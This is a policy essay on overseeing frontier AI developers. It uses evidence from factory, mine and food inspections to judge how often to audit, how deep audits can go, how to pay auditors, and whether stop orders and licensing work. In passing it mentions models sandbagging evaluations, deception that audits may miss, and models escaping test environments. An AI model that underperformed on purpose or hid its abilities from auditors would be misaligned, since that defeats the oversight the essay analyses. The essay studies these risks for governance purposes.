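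The use of standing teams in two industries does not show that the teams work. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said bank supervisors had focused so closely on individual banks that they neglected risks that spread between banks. The closest inspection evidence comes from meat plants, where officials visit daily, yet Boar's Head still had a fatal outbreak.

Supervisors who spend years at one company may also come to share its views or hope to work there. In Jin and Lee's restaurant study, inspectors new to a restaurant reported more violations than those who had inspected it before, which supports this concern. Wills's suggestions include moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before taking a job at a company they supervised, and examining one topic at several companies at once. The restaurant study supports rotation but doesn't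 show how often it should happen. Rotation is also harder with only five companies, because a supervisor who has supervised them all carries a great deal of confidential knowledge between competitors.

### How quickly an audit goes out of date

A yearly audit may suit a foundry that uses the same furnaces for 20 years, but an AI developer can release a new model between visits. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*. If an auditor visited every 1 January, the model would have been out for 206 days before the next visit. In fact, the government restricted it within about a week.

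Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Fable 5, and Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 in the first ten months of 2026, or roughly one model every two months. At that pace, if a new model is equally likely to arrive at any point between two audits, the interval between audits makes a large difference to how soon the model is audited.

| Time between assessments | Average wait after a release | Chance of an assessment in the model's first 60 days | New models between assessments |
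|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 183 days | 16% | 6 |
| Six months | 91 days | 33% | 3 |
| Three months | 46 days | 66% | 1.5 |

The chances of detection come from the same formula as for a temporary hazard in a factory. They are somewhat too low for AI because computers can keep records. An inspector who arrives after workers have filled in a trench can't tell whether its walls had supports, whereas an auditor can read the logs of a safety test from eight months earlier if the company kept them. So a yearly audit can show whether a company followed its rules, but often too late to protect anyone from the model.

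Development is also speeding up. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If that is right, a yearly audit now covers as much progress as an audit every two years did then. A law that fixes the interval between audits will therefore weaken as development speeds up, unless someone can shorten the interval.

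*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors would examine areas that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor how models behave for customers. An audit's conclusion would lapse when its assumptions stopped being true, for example if the company changed a safeguard.

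This is a sensible answer to the speed problem, and it uses scarce experts where they are most needed. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, similarly argue that a test of a model loses its value quickly as people discover new ways around its safeguards, while a review of who can approve a release remains valid for longer. Neither paper measured how much risk the different schedules would remove. Aviation and information security support the mixture by analogy, because certificates in those fields depend on conditions continuing to hold.

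When a release triggers the review, the company chooses the date, which the inspection evidence shows is a weakness. The company can prepare for the test, like a nursing home expecting its yearly visit. It also has an incentive to hurry the auditors, because delaying a release costs money. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, raised this incentive as a problem in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). She would instead assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, including those it has not released. Choosing the dates at random would also stop companies from preparing for a known date, and the evidence for random dates is better than the evidence for any particular number of audits a year.

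### Whether an auditor can see the danger

Anyone who knows what a power press looks like can see that a guard is missing, but an auditor has to test a model to find out whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. A model that does badly on the test may be harmless, or it may need better instructions. It may also be doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A company may also have trained the model on the test questions.

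Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | How auditors work | What they can still miss | Very rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks, relying heavily on what the company tells them | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Several months, gathering direct evidence from samples | Undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
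| 3 | Several years, with continuous access to the whole company | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous access, plus checks on the hardware and surprise visits | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 would not be feasible until 2027 at the earliest, and then only with large investments. The companies could easily pay for deeper audits, but the methods for them do not exist yet. Even $5 million would be about 0.015% of Anthropic's $33 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

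Managers at inspected sites have often concealed problems. Those at the Upper Big Branch mine hid hazards and injuries, and auditors in Gujarat reported false pollution readings until an experiment changed who assigned and paid them. These cases show that auditors need evidence the company cannot prepare or choose, and this lesson transfers fairly well to AI companies because they have the same incentives. Their auditors would need to run their own tests, confirm that the tested model is the one customers use, and sample logs at random.

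The Gujarat remedy itself transfers less well. A second technician could check a chimney reading by measuring again, and the law set a limit on emissions. A second AI auditor can likewise repeat a test of whether a model writes working attack software. But Khan points out that experts have not agreed on how to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about whether the same company is dangerous.

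Access inside a company helps even without an agreed measure. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team, though the team cannot see customer data, privileged legal discussions or, normally, the design of the models. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can remove passages in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly. METR's access resembles a bank examiner's, but METR lacks an examiner's legal powers, and Anthropic could presumably withdraw the access.

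### Too few disasters to count

Thousands of factories had injuries every year, so researchers could estimate that an OSHA visit cut serious injuries by about 9%. If each of the five AI developers had a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, together they would cause one every ten years on average. Audits that reduced the risk by 9% would prevent one catastrophe roughly every 110 years. Nobody could detect that effect in the records, and the technology would change beyond recognition over that time.

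Estimates of what AI audits would achieve should therefore not use the 9% figure. It measures the fall in ordinary injuries at dangerous factories, and employers can prevent many of those injuries with guards, training and more attention to safety. Audits might reduce catastrophic AI risk by much more, because most of that risk could come from one bad decision about one model, or they might not reduce it at all if the auditors test for the wrong thing. The inspection evidence doesn't show which is more likely.

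A regulator could count smaller incidents, such as a model escaping from a test environment or someone stealing its weights. But these counts depend on what companies notice and report, just as a factory's injury log does. The regulator would also have to define an incident. Khan notes that in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting serious cyber incidents, and four years later the government had still not settled what counts as one. A good audit could also look harmful in its first year, because finding incidents the company had missed would raise the number reported.

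Another possibility is to count violations of safety procedures. A regulator could randomly choose which training runs its auditors examine closely, then check whether staff skipped fewer required tests on later runs. This trial could work even with five companies, because each does many runs. It would show whether audits improve compliance, but not whether compliance prevents disasters.

### Would companies disclose less?

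A regulator's power to stop a model gives the developer a reason to learn less about it, or at least to write less down. Anthropic (2026) has proposed letting an agency act when a developer's own risk assessment finds that its models pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A manager who signs such an assessment could trigger an order against the company's main product, and the easiest way to avoid that is to describe the risk more mildly.

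The inspection evidence gives some support for this worry, since some employers seem to have recorded fewer injuries when OSHA used their logs to decide whether to inspect. Nobody has measured how strongly stop-work powers affect reporting. The effect could be worse for AI because a company can avoid discovering a dangerous ability by not testing for it, while an injured worker is hard to overlook.

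Anthropic's proposal partly addresses the problem by also allowing action when a company fails to publish a required report, hires an unqualified evaluator or denies the evaluator enough time and access. It would also penalise misleading statements and protect employees who report them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. A regulator could go further and be more lenient with developers that disclose problems promptly, but it could hardly promise never to stop a model because of something the developer reported. Regulators of mines and factories face the same difficulty, and none seems to have solved it completely.

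Published reports may also omit important details. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the company had heavily redacted METR's November report and that this made it harder for others to check. He argued that the redacted details would have shown competitors how to speed up their own work. That concern is reasonable, but it is also a reason to send the full report to a regulator.

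### Who knows enough to inspect, and who pays them

New Zealand seemed to have a reasonable number of safety inspectors when the Pike River mine exploded, but very few of them understood coal mines. AI regulators could easily have the same problem, because most people with the necessary experience work for AI companies or own shares in them. Disaster inquiries provide good evidence that specialist inspectors are needed, but they don't settle whether those inspectors should work for the government or for private firms.

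Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argues for private auditors in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June 2026 when he was about to join OpenAI. He says good auditors will expect high salaries, a lot of computing power and freedom to invent new methods, none of which government agencies can easily offer. Foreign governments may also trust a private body more than an arm of the American government. CAISI's recent history supports him. Officials fired its new head within days of hiring him, and the remaining staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the period when the new models' risks were becoming clear.

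Khan argues instead for government assessors. Private assessors are useful when there are more assessments than the government can do, which is not yet the case with five developers. Government assessors would not depend on the companies for income and could more easily use secret intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks. They would still need experience from AI companies, so Khan expects staff to move between government and the companies, and wants rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs. A mixture of government and private assessors may become sensible as the number of models grows.

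The strongest inspection evidence in this debate concerns how auditors are paid. Auditors in Gujarat became far more honest once the plants no longer chose or paid them and other technicians checked their readings. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan on which Khan comments, would have each large developer hire an auditor every year. CAISI would certify the organisations that carry out separate technical assessments, but certification would not stop a company from picking a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that the industry could pay them from a common fund. This is much closer to what worked in Gujarat, but Anthropic offers it as an option, not a requirement.

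The small number of clients makes independence difficult even for honest auditors. Some professions consider a client a threat to an audit firm's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm that earned all its fees equally from the five frontier developers would get 20% from each. To bring each share down to 10%, it would have to earn half its income elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit for this reason. They also want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit, and they urge the industry to make progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

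### Whether a stop order can stop anything

A mine inspector can check that a stop-work order is being followed by seeing whether the miners have left the tunnel. An order against an AI model is easiest to carry out when customers use the model over the internet, because it runs on computers the developer owns or rents and the developer can cut off access. The government's action against Fable 5 showed that access can be cut off quickly, but it does not show that the order prevented any harm.

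A stop-work order could cost a large AI developer billions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If an order stopped all of the company's sales for 45 days, it would lose about $8.2 billion. A 1% chance of such an order is an expected loss of $82 million, which would pay for many safety tests, so in theory the threat should be powerful. But a loss this large may make the threat less credible, as Ayres and Braithwaite found with regulators that could close a business but do little else. An order against one model or one dangerous feature would cost less, and officials would be more likely to use it.

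Internal use is harder to stop. A developer can keep running a model on its own computers after it has cut off the public, and an outsider would notice only by tracking what the computers were doing. Brundage and colleagues say such tracking is technically difficult and that less thorough audits have to rely on the company's word. A company whose models write 90% of its code would be strongly tempted to continue, since obeying a stop order would disrupt almost all of its engineering. A standing team with access to internal systems would help enforce the order. This is one of the better arguments for continuous supervision, though it rests on reasoning rather than inspection evidence.

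An order is almost useless once a developer has published a model's weights. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded the file and 99% of them obey a request to delete it. The remaining 100 can keep running the model and make as many copies as they like. A peanut butter recall that recovers 99% of the jars prevents nearly 99% of the remaining illnesses, because people can't copy the jars that are left. Khan adds that the developer cannot see how people use a published model, so incident reports will miss much of what happens. Any protection a regulator can provide therefore has to come before publication. New drugs similarly need approval before they are sold, but none of the inspection studies tested an approval system of this kind.

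### Testing with a veto and without one

OpenAI and Anthropic published rival plans for federal testing of AI models in June 2026. Once CAISI had enough experts, OpenAI's plan would require it to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

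There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. The science of testing is young, so an agency with a veto might often block harmless models. Companies learn a lot about a model's faults from ordinary use, and several evaluators may notice more problems than a single official gatekeeper would. Some inspection evidence also supports disclosure. OSHA's press releases improved compliance at other companies, probably because employers feared how their workers would react. An AI developer's customers and staff might respond similarly to a bad evaluation, but they might want the most capable model regardless.

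Khan's main objection is that publicity and lawsuits come too late to prevent a catastrophe. The deadline makes this worse, because more models would go out untested when CAISI is busy. If five developers each release six models a year and CAISI can evaluate 12, then 18 of the 30 models, or 60%, go out untested. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of release. Meat inspection supports making no release the default. Congress quickly found the money when a shortage of inspectors threatened to close meat plants in 2013, whereas food factories stay open however far the FDA falls behind on inspections. This is only one episode, but it shows that a default of no release would give companies a reason to lobby for a well-staffed regulator.

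Amodei argued that governments should be able to keep dangerous models off the market as they do with unsafe aircraft, cars and drugs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block* (2026). His strongest argument is that some harms are so severe and irreversible that it is better to prevent them than to punish whoever caused them. The same reasoning justifies clearing a mine tunnel under a cracked slab, and it applies equally to AI. However, confidence that a mine inspector can recognise a cracked slab does not justify the same confidence that an AI inspector can recognise a dangerous model.

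Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and stopping a company costs $183 million a day. Under the basic rule for stopping work, an official should then stop the company if the risk of catastrophe is above about 0.018% a day, or 0.8% over 45 days. The true cost of stopping would differ, because customers would lose more than the price they pay but could partly switch to other models. A larger problem is that nobody can currently distinguish a 0.8% risk from one ten times smaller. Anthropic's test of "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" gives no number, and OpenAI's plan doesn't define "severe risk". Mine law also relies on judgement, but rocks fall often enough for inspectors to learn to recognise a dangerous roof.

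### Licensing that nobody designed

Ball objects to a stop power without known rules. He argued that the voluntary testing programme in a June 2026 executive order had become compulsory licensing in practice, because the government restricted Fable 5 and then apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few American companies. He thought officials would keep refusing because they did not know what would satisfy them. Developers earn back much of the cost of a model in the first few months after its release, before competitors catch up, so even short delays can be expensive. They could also discourage investment in data centres and the power stations that supply them.

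Ball accepts that the dangers are real. He proposes instead that government-licensed private bodies audit each company, including how it uses AI to develop better AI, because individual models change too often to be a good basis for regulation. The auditors would begin by checking companies against their own safety plans and gradually learn enough to write better standards. A government could require certification, or encourage it by buying only from certified companies or giving them some protection from lawsuits. Ball also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which has much in common with this proposal.

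The inspection evidence supports part of Ball's scheme. Independent measurements can improve behaviour, and a regulator with many possible responses is more credible than one that can only order a shutdown. However, the Gujarat audits worked under a regulator that could punish polluters, and Ball's scheme would be weaker if certification stayed voluntary. Ball admits that checking a company against its own plan does little if the plan is poor, but he replies that nobody outside the companies could yet write a better one. That may be right for detailed technical tests, but it is less convincing for simple matters such as whether someone other than the head of sales should approve a release.

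Officials could also use a stop power for political ends, for instance if a president restricted the models of a company that had criticised the government. Anthropic's proposal would allow an agency to act only on a list of specified violations and require it to treat similar models equally. One version of the proposal would make the agency ask a court for every remedy, with temporary orders for imminent risks. OSHA is in a similar position, and in both cases a judge may act too slowly. The fast appeals available to mine operators are a useful example to follow, but there is no good inspection evidence on how often officials abuse stop powers or which safeguard best prevents abuse.

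Safeguards can also be so strong that officials could hardly ever use the power. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the advocate Nathan Calvin made this criticism in October 2026 of a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. He also objected that the draft would override significant parts of state law. Amodei replied at length and pointed to costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, including delaying Mythos.

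### Competitors at home and abroad

Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that only large companies can afford. An analyst told SiliconANGLE that the proposal looked like a market leader trying to keep its position. The direct cost of audits does little to support this suspicion. Anthropic's rules would cover only companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. Delays could hurt a new company more, especially if it depends on a single model and the established companies have already hired the few good auditors.

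The fear of losing ground to China or another rival is also more about delay than cost. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a new test delays every release by 30 days. If they keep working on the next model in the meantime, their lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. If oversight instead slows their research by 10% and rivals continue at their old pace, the lead shrinks by more than a month every year. Pre-release tests mostly delay releases, while an order against internal use slows research.

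The California and OSHA lottery studies found no significant damage to inspected companies' sales or survival. That is mildly reassuring about the burden of an audit, but those factories faced occasional visits, not a ban on selling their newest product during an international race. So there is no inspection evidence on whether stop-work powers would cause the United States to lose its lead. According to thezvi's account of Anthropic's share-sale documents, the company accepts resident evaluators but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.
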